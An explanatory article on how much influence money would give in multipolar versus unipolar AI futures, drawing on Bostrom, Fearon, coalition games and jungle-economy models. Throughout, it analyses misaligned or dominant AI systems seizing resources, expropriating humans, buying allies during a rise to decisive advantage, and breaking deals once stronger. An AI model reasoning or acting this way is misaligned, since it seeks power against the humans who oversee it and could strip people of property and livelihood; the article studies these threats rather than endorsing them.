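# Money as a means of influence among many competing AI systems

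## What are multipolar and unipolar AI worlds, and what does money do in them?

People who study the long-term future of artificial intelligence (AI) often sort the possibilities by how many parties end up holding power. In a unipolar world, one decision-maker can overrule everyone else. In a multipolar world, several AI systems or groups hold power and none can overrule the rest. A decision-maker whom nobody can resist may have little reason to pay for anything, but a party with strong rivals needs chips, electricity, permits and allies that it does not control, and paying is one way to get them. How much influence money would give in a multipolar world is an open question, and the answer affects what governments and owners of capital could still offer to powerful AI systems.

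### One power or many

An older term for the single decision-maker is "singleton", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defined in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. By his definition, a singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. It therefore ultimately decides who owns what.

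Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a friendly superintelligent machine. He allowed that a singleton could contain an enormous variety of agents with their own goals, much as a liberal democracy does, so people might well use money every day inside one. But *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), an essay comparing the two kinds of world, says that under a singleton, wealth and property rights continue only at the singleton's whim. That seems right for an all-powerful machine but less so for a world republic, where voters may have good reasons to keep property law stable. Even then, no outside party could make the republic keep its promises.

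Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for the lead that would produce a singleton. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) quotes his definition, "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable complete world domination". The 2023 paper gives a stricter definition, in which the holder has an effective countermeasure to every move its opponents could make.

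Whether a leader gets that far may come down to timing. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in a draft on what they call the polarity problem, built a simple model with two AI systems. The leader attacks as soon as it can, and the follower prepares a defence as soon as it can. The outcome is unipolar if

attack time < lag time + defence time,

where the lag is how far the follower trails the leader. Say an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 10. A follower that is 15 days behind has its defence up on day 25 and survives. A follower that is 25 days behind would need until day 35, and by then it has lost. The model is crude on purpose. An attack disables its victim for good or fails completely, and the two systems never bargain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that large gains from trade might give the leader a reason to keep a deal instead of attacking, which would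 favour a multipolar outcome. If so, trade could be part of what keeps a world multipolar in the first place.

Real cases fall between the extremes. An attacker might, for example, disable only a few key rivals. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* describes a range of multipolar worlds, from an oligopoly of a few AI systems, which game theory can model, to a "fully diluted" world of almost countless systems, which the tools of economics and evolution fit better. Among three powers, every large payment would be a diplomatic act, since paying one may alarm another. If there were millions, no single deal would matter much, and money would exert influence through prices, as in an ordinary market.

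A faction is any party that acts as a unit, whether it is an AI system, a company, a state, or a coalition of these. Some factions could be misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developers and users did not intend. A misaligned system still needs chips and electricity, and it may pay for them if stealing them is harder.

A multipolar world could still be dangerous. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that many misaligned systems of similar ability could cause a catastrophe while competing and coordinating with one another, so long as the result leaves humans out. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are tentatively more hopeful. They reason that if one AI system in ten shares human values, a single winner has a ten percent chance of sharing them, whereas in a large population about a tenth of the powers would advocate for humanity. Such a minority could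 gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states often do. But Bostrom (2017), in an article on openness in AI development, notes that the existence of many competing modern humans did little for the other hominid species. Where money is concerned, the disagreement depends largely on whether humans would own anything that AI factions want to buy, and whether they could hold on to it.

### What money is, and what it is for

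*Money in the modern economy* (McLeay, Radia and Thomas, 2014), written for the Bank of England, describes most money as an IOU that is special because everyone trusts that other people will accept it. The paper lists three main types of money: currency, bank deposits, and the reserves that commercial banks hold at the central bank. Most money is bank deposits, which commercial banks create.

Private IOUs could do the same job on a small scale. The Bank of England's *Why does money depend on trust?* explains that a large economy produces long chains of them. A baker ends up relying on the promise of a stranger several steps removed, and also has to check that the note is genuine. With a common issuer, everyone relies on that issuer's promise instead.

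Money therefore gives a faction influence only if other factions keep accepting it and someone enforces ownership. A bank balance is an entry in a bank's records. It buys something only if the bank honours the entry and a court, or some other force, stops rivals from taking it. Gold does not depend on an issuer, but its owner still has to guard it.

A commenter on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, observed that something counts as money only when distinct agents trade it. On this view, a superintelligence resembles a large island whose internal trade never shows up in the outside economy. A million copies of one AI system with a shared goal might exchange chips and data without payment, and money would start to matter only when they traded with agents outside their faction.

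Factions can use money with one another in ways that carry different risks. Buying goods requires the least trust. When one faction buys chips from another, the goods and the payment change hands together, so the seller only has to believe that someone else will accept the money later. Rewarding actions is harder because the act and the payment usually come at different times. If one faction pays another to join a coalition or stay out of a fight, each has to worry about whether the other will keep its side of the deal.

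Storing power for later is the most demanding use of money, since the saver depends on institutions that may not exist by then. According to Grace's *Superintelligence 17*, a summary of a later chapter of Bostrom's book, if cheap machine substitutes for human workers arrive quickly, with little regulation and strong protection of property rights, capital will earn all of the income, and the humans who own capital will become very wealthy. The prediction about their wealth depends on that protection of property rights. Savings can also come to buy less power even if the law still protects them. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out in the 2014 discussion that a sudden change in which resources matter could lift a company from 0.01% of the world's resources to 90%. He thought such a jump fairly unlikely, but if it happened, cash would buy a much smaller share of the world's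 resources than before.

### Paying in kind

Factions can also pay in kind, without any currency, by offering compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems), technology, territory, or a share of future resources. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* gives an extreme example of sharing future resources, in which AI systems stuck in a stalemate on Earth might agree to divide the universe in proportion to their relative power.

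The recipient of money can spend it with anyone, while chips are useful only to someone who can house and power them or who knows a buyer. But chips keep working after a currency collapses. Payments in kind also differ from one another. A faction cannot take back a technology once it has explained how it works, but the owner of a data centre can cut off a tenant at any time. A share of distant galaxies is only a promise, so accepting it takes far more trust than accepting a banknote.

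In a working market these differences shrink, because money and goods convert into each other. In 2017 Bostrom described computing power as "quite fungible with wealth", so a rich faction can usually buy a lot of compute. If chip owners stop selling, though, a large bank balance doesn't help. So when one power wins another's support by giving it weapons or land, this shows that payment can work, but not yet that payment in money can.

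### The argument for money

The case for money as a means of influence among competing AI systems has six steps:

1. Several factions survive, and none can overrule the rest.
2. Each holds something that others want, such as compute, energy, technology, skilled staff or legal authority.
3. Taking it by force is costly. A fight uses up resources, may wreck the prize, and can turn bystanders into enemies.
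4. The holder will often part with it for less than the fight would cost.
5. Payment is then the cheapest way to get it, and money is often the easiest form of payment.
6. So a faction with more money can get more of what it wants from the others.

This argument requires force to be expensive, though it doesn't require the factions to like each other or share any values. The evidence that force would be expensive is thin. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* draws on multiplayer strategy games, where the leading player can beat any rival alone but not several together, so the rivals, seeing this, combine. It concedes that the effect is stronger in games than in history, because players communicate instantly and mostly care about winning, while empires had slow messengers and other concerns. AI systems may be more like the players. But Bostrom (2017) warned that some future technology, perhaps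 in biology or cyberwarfare, could favour attack over defence. If one faction could disable another's computers overnight at little cost, step 3 would fail, and factions would lose their reason to pay.

Enforcement is a second weak point, because wealth that its owner cannot protect mainly gives others a reason to attack. Bostrom imagined many AI systems competing for human customers and investors by offering good deals, as companies do, but he questioned how long this balance would last without a state strong enough to regulate them. He also offered a less attractive comparison to seventeenth-century Europe, with the AI systems as the stronger states and human populations as little principalities hoping to side with the winning coalition. Christiano similarly thought it much more likely that others would seize an economically dominant firm's assets by force than that a productive firm would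 start stealing the world's resources and get away with it.

Even two factions that would both gain from a deal may not trust each other to keep it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein take this problem from the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that bargains can fail when the parties have private information about their strength and reasons to misstate it, or when one side cannot commit to the terms. A weaker AI system that pays a stronger one to leave it alone may gain very little, because the stronger one can take the payment and attack next year with at least as good a chance of winning. This reasoning assumes that the systems have no built-in drive to keep promises and deal with each other only once. Factions that expect to deal with each other for decades have reputations to lose, so the problem is probably less severe than the model implies. However, a faction that expects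 to win outright soon has little reason to protect its reputation.

A different objection to step 5 is that there may be better substitutes for money. Factions might prefer chips to dollars, agree on how to divide future resources, or find ways to coordinate without payment. In that case, money would matter little even if the rest of the argument held.

Step 1 is also uncertain, because many factions may exist at the start and not survive if growth compounds in favour of whoever is ahead. It is less clear that money would be what eliminated them. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* doubts that a leader in a close race could buy its way to dominance by poaching rivals' staff or outbidding them for all the compute, because building up that much capital would probably take longer than the few months separating the competitors. Buying an ally or a year's supply of electricity takes much less capital,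 so the same doubt doesn't apply.

### Where the world stands in December 2026

Today's world is closer to multipolar than unipolar, but the factions that matter are still human organisations. Several developers have leading models of similar strength, and none is close to a decisive strategic advantage. At the level of states, Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* describes the AI world as bipolar. As of May 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the global performance of GPU clusters, the linked chips that train and run AI models, and China had 15 percent. Segal also treats the leading laboratories as powers in their own right. Private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government put roughly $3.3 billion into nondefence AI research and development in the 2025 fiscal year. Governments still have authority over the companies, though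 the relationship is sometimes strained. The Pentagon designated the developer Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, even as the American military was using its model Claude. In China, Segal writes, the Communist Party is clearly in command. AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, already spend money on behalf of the people and companies that own it. Most of those purchases are backed by courts and banks, so they are weak evidence about how money would work among AI factions that no state could discipline.

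## Why would a single dominant AI have no one worth paying?

An AI system that wants something can make it, take it from whoever has it, or pay for it. It has a reason to pay only when paying leaves it better off than making or taking would. Companies and states face the same choice, and they often pay because theft would lead to court cases or war. A dominant AI lacks that reason to pay because no one can impose serious consequences on it for theft.

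### Make, take or pay

Suppose an AI system needs a crew to repair the cooling in its data centre. Building robots for the job would cost 40, in whatever unit the system counts its costs. Forcing the crew to work would cost 10 if nobody can object, so the system will pay at most 10. If the crew can't do the job for less than 15, the system uses force.

Suppose there are now rivals who punish theft, perhaps because they could be the next victims. If there is a 50 percent chance that they respond, and their response would cost the thief 120, taking costs 10 + 0.5 × 120 = 70 on average. Making is cheaper at 40, so the system will pay up to 40 (if the repair is worth that much to it), and the crew can charge anything from 15 to 40.

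| Situation | Cost of making | Cost of taking | Most it will pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can object | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Rivals punish theft | 40 | 70 | 40 |

Even a 10 percent chance that rivals will punish the system raises its cost of taking to 22, which leaves room for a deal with this crew. But rivals cannot raise the price above the cost of making. If robots could do the repair for 5, the system would pay at most 5, however many rivals were watching, and the crew would get no work. A dominant AI has no punishment to fear, and if it is also superintelligent, it can probably make most things cheaply, so it could avoid paying a human seller either by taking what it needs or by making it.

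### The billionaire and the cookie

Yudkowsky (2024) argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that the size of the solar system is no reason to expect superintelligent systems to leave Earth alone, as some optimists do. Earth catches about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, so a superintelligence collecting all the Sun's light would have to give up that fraction of it to keep Earth lit. Yudkowsky compares this to Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion but does not give $77, about the same fraction of his wealth, to whoever asks for it.

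Humanity could try to buy the sunlight instead, but Yudkowsky compares this to trying to sell Arnault an Oreo cookie for $77. Even if Arnault would get more than $77 worth of pleasure from the cookie, he won't pay that much if he can get one for less elsewhere.

The usual reply is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky accepts the principle and gives an example. In Freedonia, 10 hot dogs take 6 hours of work and 15 buns take 4 hours. In Sylvania, either job takes 10 hours. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, it works 25 hours and Sylvania 45. Sylvania is slower at both jobs, but a hot dog takes as much labour there as 1.5 buns, compared with 2.25 in Freedonia, so both countries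 gain by trading 2 buns for each hot dog.

However, the example assumes that Sylvania survives and keeps its land. That assumption failed in Yudkowsky's counterexamples. After the car arrived, a horse's work was not always worth the hay it ate. European settlers could gain more by taking Native American land than by trading with the people who lived on it. An AI would profit from leaving Earth its sunlight only if humans could use that light to produce more of what the AI wants than the AI could produce with it, which would be surprising.

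So comparative advantage leaves a gap over income and another over safety. On income, Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, uses a standard formula in which output depends on technology A, labour L and capital K:

Y = A·Lᵃ·Kᵇ, which gives a wage of a·A·Lᵃ⁻¹·Kᵇ.

Because a is less than 1, adding workers lowers the wage unless capital or technology grows too. If a is 0.6 and AI systems multiply the supply of labour by ten while nothing else changes, the wage falls by about 60 percent. AI systems would also build factories and invent things, and Barnett thinks this could keep wages up for many years. But land and energy are harder to expand, and technology has physical limits. In a purely human economy, wages that fall too low eventually leave fewer workers, which pushes wages back up. Once AI systems can do all the work, wages can fall to the cost of running them,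 which may be far below the cost of feeding a person. Barnett puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

The blog post *Wages under superintelligence* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. If AI systems produce more from every unit of capital than humans do, they outbid humans for tools and machines, and people earn only what they can make with their bare hands.

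Other economists expect the cost of making to stay high. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) argues that wages will approach the value of what the compute needed to do a person's work could produce in other uses. That could be a good wage if compute is scarce and has better uses. Fortune (2026) reports Restrepo's claim that average wages would be higher than before if compute and human skill were the only scarce resources, although labour's share of the economy would shrink. That condition leaves out scarce land and energy, which are the basis of Barnett's pessimism. The economics writer Noah Smith also finds hope in the limited supply of AI. However, *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) notes that he makes an exception for a world where energy can be turned into computing, because starving humans to make more AI could then be profitable.

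Barnett adds that people with low wages could still live well on dividends, welfare payments or charity. But dividends are only as safe as the property behind them. The second gap is that comparative advantage only compares trading with not trading, and doesn't address robbery.

### An economy that runs on strength

*Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) presents an economic model of robbery. The model replaces ownership in the textbook market with a ranking of agents by strength, and a stronger agent can take anything a weaker one has. The model is in equilibrium when no agent wants to take anything more from a weaker agent or from the unclaimed goods.

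In their simplest case there are as many houses as agents, and each agent can use only one. The strongest takes its favourite, the second strongest takes its favourite among the rest, and so on down to the weakest. Prices play no part in who gets what. Piccione and Rubinstein then give the houses to a chief who only wants gold, and let merchants with different amounts of gold buy them. The richest merchant gets first choice. If the order of wealth matches the order of strength, every merchant ends up in the same house as in the jungle.

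Under Piccione and Rubinstein's usual assumptions, the jungle outcome is efficient, meaning that no reallocation could help one agent without hurting another. The weakest agent still gets only what the others leave, and anything is left only because the model limits how much each agent can consume. They accept that without such limits the strongest agent would get everything. People can eat only so much, but an AI system might always have a use for more energy. Yudkowsky expects at least some systems to be like that, because a company whose AI settled for one small solar panel in the woods would consider it a failure and build another AI.

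The model also assumes that the strong lose nothing by taking from the weak and that the weak cannot join forces. These are roughly the conditions of a unipolar world, although the jungle can have any number of inhabitants. A thousand AI systems in a strict pecking order would have no more reason to pay the systems below them than a singleton would. Whether stronger systems have reason to pay depends on whether weaker ones, alone or together, can inflict losses on those that take from them.

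Even partial protection from seizure brings some trade back. *Equilibrium in the Jungle Edgeworth Box* (Houba and Luttens, 2025) models a stronger agent that can seize some combinations of goods but not others, after which both sides bargain. In the paper's example, the weaker agent starts with all four units of each of two goods. If the stronger agent can dictate the later bargain, it first takes one unit of one good and all four of the other, which leaves the weaker agent badly in need of a trade. The stronger agent ends up with 3.25 units of each good and the weaker with 0.75. If the weaker agent dictates the bargain instead, it keeps about 1.7 of each. Some payment happens in both cases, but the earlier theft skews the price.

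### When the strong stop buying

Payment can also stop when nobody steals. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) modelled such an economy, made up of humans and AI agents, in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*. Each agent divides its money between buying from others and "buying from itself", which means producing for its own use and keeping the money. It chooses the split that serves it best in the long run and never changes it. The total amount of money is fixed, and a dollar spent with a given supplier always brings the same benefit.

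With two agents, let A spend a share p of its money on B's products, and B a share q on A's. In the long run A holds q/(p + q) of all the money, so the more it buys, the less it has. If A gets a benefit of a from a dollar spent on itself and b from a dollar spent on B, its long-run benefit is

V(A) = q[pb + (1 − p)a] / (p + q).

Trade is most attractive to A when B spends everything on A, so q = 1. If A buys nothing, it ends up with all the money and its benefit is a. If it spends everything on B, it holds half the money and its benefit is b/2. Buying is worthwhile only if b is at least twice a. If A gets 10 per dollar from its own work and 18 from B's, it should still do the work itself.

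B faces the same condition, and neither buys anything in equilibrium unless both can at least double their benefit per dollar. Even when both can, they may still not trade, because an agent that buys from someone who never buys back runs out of money.

Cai and colleagues then consider two powerful AI agents and two less capable humans, where either AI agent offers any buyer more per dollar than either human does. No money passes between the two groups in any equilibrium. The AI agents have no reason to buy from the humans, and the humans can't afford to buy from agents that never buy from them. The AI agents therefore neither contribute anything to the humans nor take anything from them.

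This is weak evidence that real trade would stop. In the hot dog example Sylvania makes a sale because its price is attractive, but a weak seller in this model can't cut its price to win a customer. Nor can the agents borrow, sell land or change their spending when money runs low. The model is more useful on a smaller point, that money does more for a buyer when the seller spends it with that buyer in turn. In one example an agent does best to spend everything with a supplier offering a benefit of 1 per dollar and nothing with one offering 9.8, because the first supplier spends half its money with the agent and the second only 1 percent.

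### Reasons to keep paying

Matthew Barnett is pessimistic about wages, but he doubts that misaligned AI systems would turn to force. A system that only wants paperclips could take a job and spend its wages on paperclips. War is usually more wasteful than trade, and a takeover might fail or be discovered early, especially if it needs many allies. AI systems may also want to protect property in general, because today's best system will soon be obsolete and would not want newer ones to take what it owns. Barnett expects AI systems, rather than human police, to enforce the law.

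One weakness in Barnett's argument is that AI systems might agree to expropriate only humans, and trust each other to stop there. Barnett replies that such agreements are hard to reach among huge numbers of systems, and that the line between humans and AI is not the obvious one to divide along. That seems plausible in a world with many AI systems. But nearly every step of his argument relies on the existence of other powers. A single dominant AI has no allies who might betray it and no court to face, and it can decide whether anyone builds a successor. Barnett considers his argument stronger if no small group can take over the world.

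Another reply is that some useful services can't be taken by force. *We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) argues that ants could do useful work for humans, and that the main obstacle to trade is that nobody can explain the offer to an ant. People often dismiss trade with AI by comparing humans to ants, but AI systems can talk to people. Ants could clean pipes, chase off pests or leave the house when asked. Grace estimates that a million ants would work for about $5 of sugar a day and could keep a small cafeteria's floor clean, while human cleaners charge around $35 an hour. Humans can't get these services by force, since killing the ants yields only some dirt and crumbs.

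Grace is right that skills are harder to steal than goods, but people have often forced others to work. Rubinstein, in closing remarks on the jungle model, points to the long history of slavery as a reason not to treat labour as a special case. Forced workers may hide what they know or do a bad job, so taking a service is probably harder than taking a house. The bigger problem is that a dominant AI may be able to do the work itself. Grace concedes that AI systems will probably be able to do everything humans do at some point, though she thinks humans might still be useful in some niches for a while after AI becomes powerful.

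Thompson (2025) goes furthest in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, arguing that even an AI with no rivals might not take all it can. In his example, an AI wants zinc that humans own. If humans can punish theft, it buys the zinc. If they can't, but can move to a rival AI's territory, it takes less so that they don't leave. If they have nowhere to go, a patient AI still leaves them enough to stay productive, much as a sensible dictator taxes people without ruining them. If the AI has no long-term stake in humanity, people can threaten to produce only what they need to survive. The AI can't steal zinc that nobody has mined, so it may have to pay in advance. In Thompson's account, the worst outcome requires an AI that humans can neither punish nor escape and that cares little about the future.

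This is an exception to the idea that a singleton never pays anyone, but it lasts only while human work is worth having. An AI that can mine zinc more cheaply with its own machines loses nothing when the miners stop work, and it may want their land.

### Paying on the way up

A future singleton has to rise first, and until it has won it must still pay for whatever chips and power it can neither make nor safely take. Mohseni offers a model of how long this lasts. Let θ be the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without human labour and institutions, and γ the damage humans could do if bargaining failed, as a fraction of that same output. The largest share of resources the AI would give up for a deal is then

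1 − θ + γ.

The term 1 − θ is the share of output the AI would lose without humans, and γ is the share it would lose by fighting them. An AI that could produce 70 percent of its output alone, and that humans could not harm, would give up as much as 30 percent of resources. If it no longer needed humans but they could still destroy a tenth of its output, it would give up 10 percent. As its output grows, the same damage becomes a smaller fraction of it, and the share the AI would give up shrinks towards zero unless it cares about humans. Mohseni assumes that AI systems will become more independent as they become more capable, but allows that new kinds of human work might keep appearing.

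Salib and Goldstein (2026) want to give AI systems the right to own property and make contracts, so that trade with humans can replace conflict. Mohseni notes that even they exclude the most capable systems, because such systems may need nothing from humans and risk nothing by attacking them.

Money that an AI pays during its rise to dominance still has real effects. A supplier can spend it at once on food or houses, and a rival can spend it on defences. The winner would decide whether any savings kept their value and whether to honour a promise to pay after victory. A chip maker that foresaw this might refuse to sell, but its refusal would achieve little if a competitor took the order.

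### Prices inside a singleton

A singleton might still use prices for its own planning. Suppose it runs a million copies of itself and has to decide which ones get the fastest chips. It could give each copy a budget of credits and let them bid, so that the chips go to the most valuable jobs. That may be a good way to plan, but the credits would have no power over the singleton, which could reset every balance at any time. Copies that share its goals don't need to be paid to cooperate, so the credits would only show where chips are most useful.

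Piccione and Rubinstein show something similar for the jungle. After the strong have taken what they want, an economist can often find prices that fit the result and use them to measure each agent's wealth, even though nobody pays them. Such prices can be a poor guide to power. If the strongest agent loves a hut that everyone else ranks last, some prices that fit the outcome make that agent the poorest in the jungle, even though it could take the villa next door at any time.

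## When can a payment win an ally?

In a world with several powers, a faction that would lose alone can often win with help. The price of that help depends on how badly the faction needs it, who else could supply it and who else is bidding for it. A potential ally may still reject a generous offer, because the faction may have no reason to pay once it has won.

### Three factions and one prize

Game theorists use coalition games to study alliances. A coalition game gives every group S of players a value v(S), which is what the group can secure without the others' help. A side payment is a transfer from one player to another in return for an action, such as joining a coalition. Side payments let the members of a coalition divide their winnings however they agree.

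In a simple example, three factions, A, B and C, have strengths of 45, 35 and 20. Any coalition with more than half of the total strength wins a prize of 100. No faction can win alone, but any two can, since even B and C have 55 together. So a coalition's value v is 0 for a single faction and 100 for any pair or for all three.

The Shapley value measures what each player contributes. Imagine that the factions join one at a time in a random order, and each receives whatever its arrival adds to the value of the group. A faction's Shapley value is its average over all the orders. For n players, the formula is

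φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum covers every group S that leaves out player i, and |S| is the number of members in S. Three factions can arrive in six orders. The first arrival adds nothing, the second adds 100 because two factions can win, and the third adds nothing. Each faction comes second in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of one third of the prize. C has less than half of A's strength, but its support is worth just as much.

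The core is a test of whether a division can last. A division is in the core if it hands out the whole prize and no group could get more by breaking away:

Σ xᵢ over all players = v(everyone), and Σ xᵢ over S ≥ v(S) for every group S.

In the example, each pair must receive at least 100. Adding up the three pairs counts every faction twice, so the factions would need at least 150 between them, and there is only 100. The core is therefore empty, which means that for any division, someone can make a better offer to break it. If A and B agree to take 50 each, C can offer A 60 and keep 40. B can then offer C 50, which leaves A with nothing, so A has a reason to make its own offer. Even an equal three-way split fails, since any two factions could drop the third and take 50 each. Something outside the game has to end the bidding, such as a deadline or a penalty for switching sides.

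### When an ally's price collapses

If the strengths are instead 55, 30 and 15, A can win alone, so the support of B and C is worth nothing to A. B and C can't win without A, even together. The table also includes a case in between, where A has exactly half the total strength.

| Strengths of A, B, C | Who can win | Shapley values | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45, 35, 20 | Any two | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | Empty |
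| 50, 30, 20 | A with either of the others | 66.7, 16.7, 16.7 | Only 100, 0, 0 |
| 55, 30, 15 | A alone | 100, 0, 0 | Only 100, 0, 0 |

A gains only 10 points of strength between the first row and the last, but the other two factions lose all their bargaining power. The loss is sudden. When A has 49 and the others have 31 and 20, any two factions can still win, and C's Shapley value is still a third. A faction that sells its support should therefore do so before the buyer gets near the threshold, and a buyer that is growing quickly may prefer to wait.

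How sharply C's price collapses depends on the contest. Suppose a coalition's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength. C, with 20 of the 100 points, then adds 20 percentage points to the chances of any group it joins, whether A has 45 points or 55. C's price doesn't collapse, but A gains nothing by paying it. If A has 45 points, for example, the two together win 65 percent of the time, which is the sum of their separate chances. Most real contests probably fall between this case and the first, in which the price collapses. A race for a decisive strategic advantage is closer to the first, since a faction with that advantage no longer needs allies.

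### What sets the price

An ally is pivotal if a coalition wins with it and loses without it. An ally's strength affects what it can charge only by making it pivotal, which is why C can charge as much as B in the first row of the table.

An ally costs less when another can take its place. In the middle row, A needs only one ally, and either B or C will do. If C asks for 10, B can offer the same help for 9, and the two can keep undercutting each other until the payment barely covers the cost of helping. That is why the core gives A everything. But if B and C agree not to undercut each other, they can hold out for much more, since A can't win without at least one of them.

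Competing buyers raise the price of an ally. If A and B refuse to join forces in the earlier example, with strengths of 45, 35 and 20, each needs C to win. Each would rather give C 90 of the prize of 100 and keep 10 than lose, so the weakest faction could end up with nearly the whole prize. Wealth helps less when the bidders can pay out of their winnings, because a poor faction can promise C 90 as easily as a rich one. Savings matter when C insists on payment in advance.

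The terms of an offer can matter as much as its size. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that an outsider can control a committee's decision at no cost if it can reward decisive votes differently from other votes. Suppose each of three members loses 10 if a proposal passes by majority vote. The outsider promises each member who votes yes 11 if their vote is decisive and 1 if it isn't. A member who expects the other two to split gains 1 overall by voting yes. A member who expects them to agree can't change the result, but still gets 1 for voting yes. So all three vote yes, no single vote is decisive, and the outsider pays 3 for a decision that costs the members 30. The outsider could also reduce the payment for non-decisive votes to almost zero.

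This trick works because the members can't coordinate and believe the outsider would pay the 11. Factions that can talk to each other and sign a joint refusal would be harder to exploit.

### Buying more support than needed

Many models of coalitions assume or predict that a buyer will pay for just enough support to win. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) shows that a larger coalition can be cheaper if a rival gets a last chance to break it up.

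Suppose that the buyer needs m votes and pays for k of them, and that a rival would spend up to W to stop it. The rival has to win back k − m + 1 votes. If the voters don't care about the issue itself, the buyer must make each vote cost the rival about W/(k − m + 1), so it pays roughly

k × W / (k − m + 1).

With seven voters and four votes needed, buying a bare majority costs 4W, because the rival has to win back only one voter, so each of the four must be paid W. Buying five votes costs 2.5W, six cost 2W, and all seven cost 1.75W.

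*Buying Supermajorities in the Lab* (Fehrler and Schneider, 2019) tested the model with students in Zurich, who played the two lobbies while a computer cast the votes. In one scenario, the rival would pay up to 12, and offers had to be whole numbers. The cheapest safe plan was to pay four voters 4 each and three voters 3 each, 25 in total, so that even the four cheapest voters would cost the rival 13. Buying only four voters would have cost 13 each, or 52 in total.

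Buying a bare majority is better when voters strongly dislike the cause, because each extra recruit then needs a lot of compensation. When each of seven voters' dislike was worth 19.5 and the rival would pay 12, the cheapest plan was to buy four votes for 128, whereas buying all seven would have cost 158. When the rival would pay 60, the best coalition grew to six. *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures* (Banks, 2000) corrected Groseclose and Snyder's condition for when bare majorities form, but the basic trade-off is the same.

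The students did buy supermajorities, and most changes between scenarios went in the predicted direction, but the model predicted the exact number and size of the bribes poorly. It also wrongly predicted that, when voters strongly disliked the cause, a more determined rival would lead the first lobby to buy more votes. The first lobby bought fewer on average, because about a third of the students in that role bid nothing. The model did worse when both lobbies made their offers at the same time.

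Factions may fit the last-chance assumption better than legislators do, since an ally can change sides at any time until the fight is over. But buying spare allies saves money only when there are many potential allies. If A needs one of two allies and an outside rival would pay 30 to stop it, A must pay either just over 30 to one of them or just over 15 to each, so the total is about the same. Buying spare allies is therefore unlikely to save money among three or four great powers.

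### Deals that both sides want and cannot keep

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational states ever fight, given that war destroys things both sides could have shared. Let p be A's chance of beating B for a prize of size 1, and let c_A and c_B be what a war would cost each of them. If neither side likes gambling, both prefer peace whenever A's share x satisfies

p − c_A < x < p + c_B.

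In Fearon's example, two players can split $100 or pay $20 each to fight over all of it with equal chances. Fighting is worth an average of $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. When a prize is hard to divide, a side payment can compensate whoever goes without it, as when the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Mafia bosses have instead used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

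Private information can make such a deal impossible. If each player is certain of victory, each values the fight at $80 and no split satisfies both. They can't resolve this just by sharing what they know, since either might bluff. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence, but revealing how it planned to win would have made winning harder. An ally selling its support may also bluff about what the other side has offered.

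A deal can also fail because of a commitment problem, meaning that one side will later gain by breaking it. Suppose both sides know that A would conquer B with probability 0.9, and that the war would cost each of them $1 trillion. If B's property is worth $20 trillion, war is worth $17 trillion to A and $1 trillion to B, so both would gain from a deal that leaves B with $2 trillion. They could also roll a ten-sided die and let B go free only on a ten, which would give the same odds as the war without the damage.

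Neither deal holds if nobody can enforce it. If the die lands on ten, A can still start the war and win it nine times out of ten, so B's chance of staying free falls from 10 percent to 1 percent. If B instead surrenders in return for $2 trillion, A controls B's territory and can take the money back. B may therefore choose to fight, although both sides know of a better outcome.

Fearon describes three situations that create this problem. In the first, the side that attacks first has a large advantage. Say A wins 80 percent of the time if it strikes first and 30 percent if it strikes second, and each side's losses from a war equal a fifth of the prize. A needs at least 60 percent of the prize to hold back, and B needs at least 50 percent, so no split satisfies both. Fearon doubts that this explains many wars by itself, and notes that even in July 1914 leaders did not reason this way. He thinks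 a first-strike advantage more often leaves less room for a deal.

In the second situation, one side is growing stronger. Suppose the prize yields 1 every year, and each side values next year's income at 90 percent of this year's, so owning the prize forever is worth 10. A has a 40 percent chance of beating B today and will have an 80 percent chance from next year on. A war costs B 1. If B attacks now, it can expect 60 percent of 10, minus 1, which is 5. If it waits, A can give it at most this year's income of 1. From next year A will be strong enough to demand 90 percent, and the remaining tenth is worth only 0.9 to B today. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.9, so B attacks to avoid the poor terms it would have to accept later, even if it expects no invasion.

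In Fearon's model, the rising state, A, can offer its rival, B, only a share of each year's prize. If A also had savings, it could close the gap with a payment of just over 3.1 today and still do better than by fighting. The payment could prevent the war, but only if B could keep it somewhere that A couldn't reach after growing stronger.

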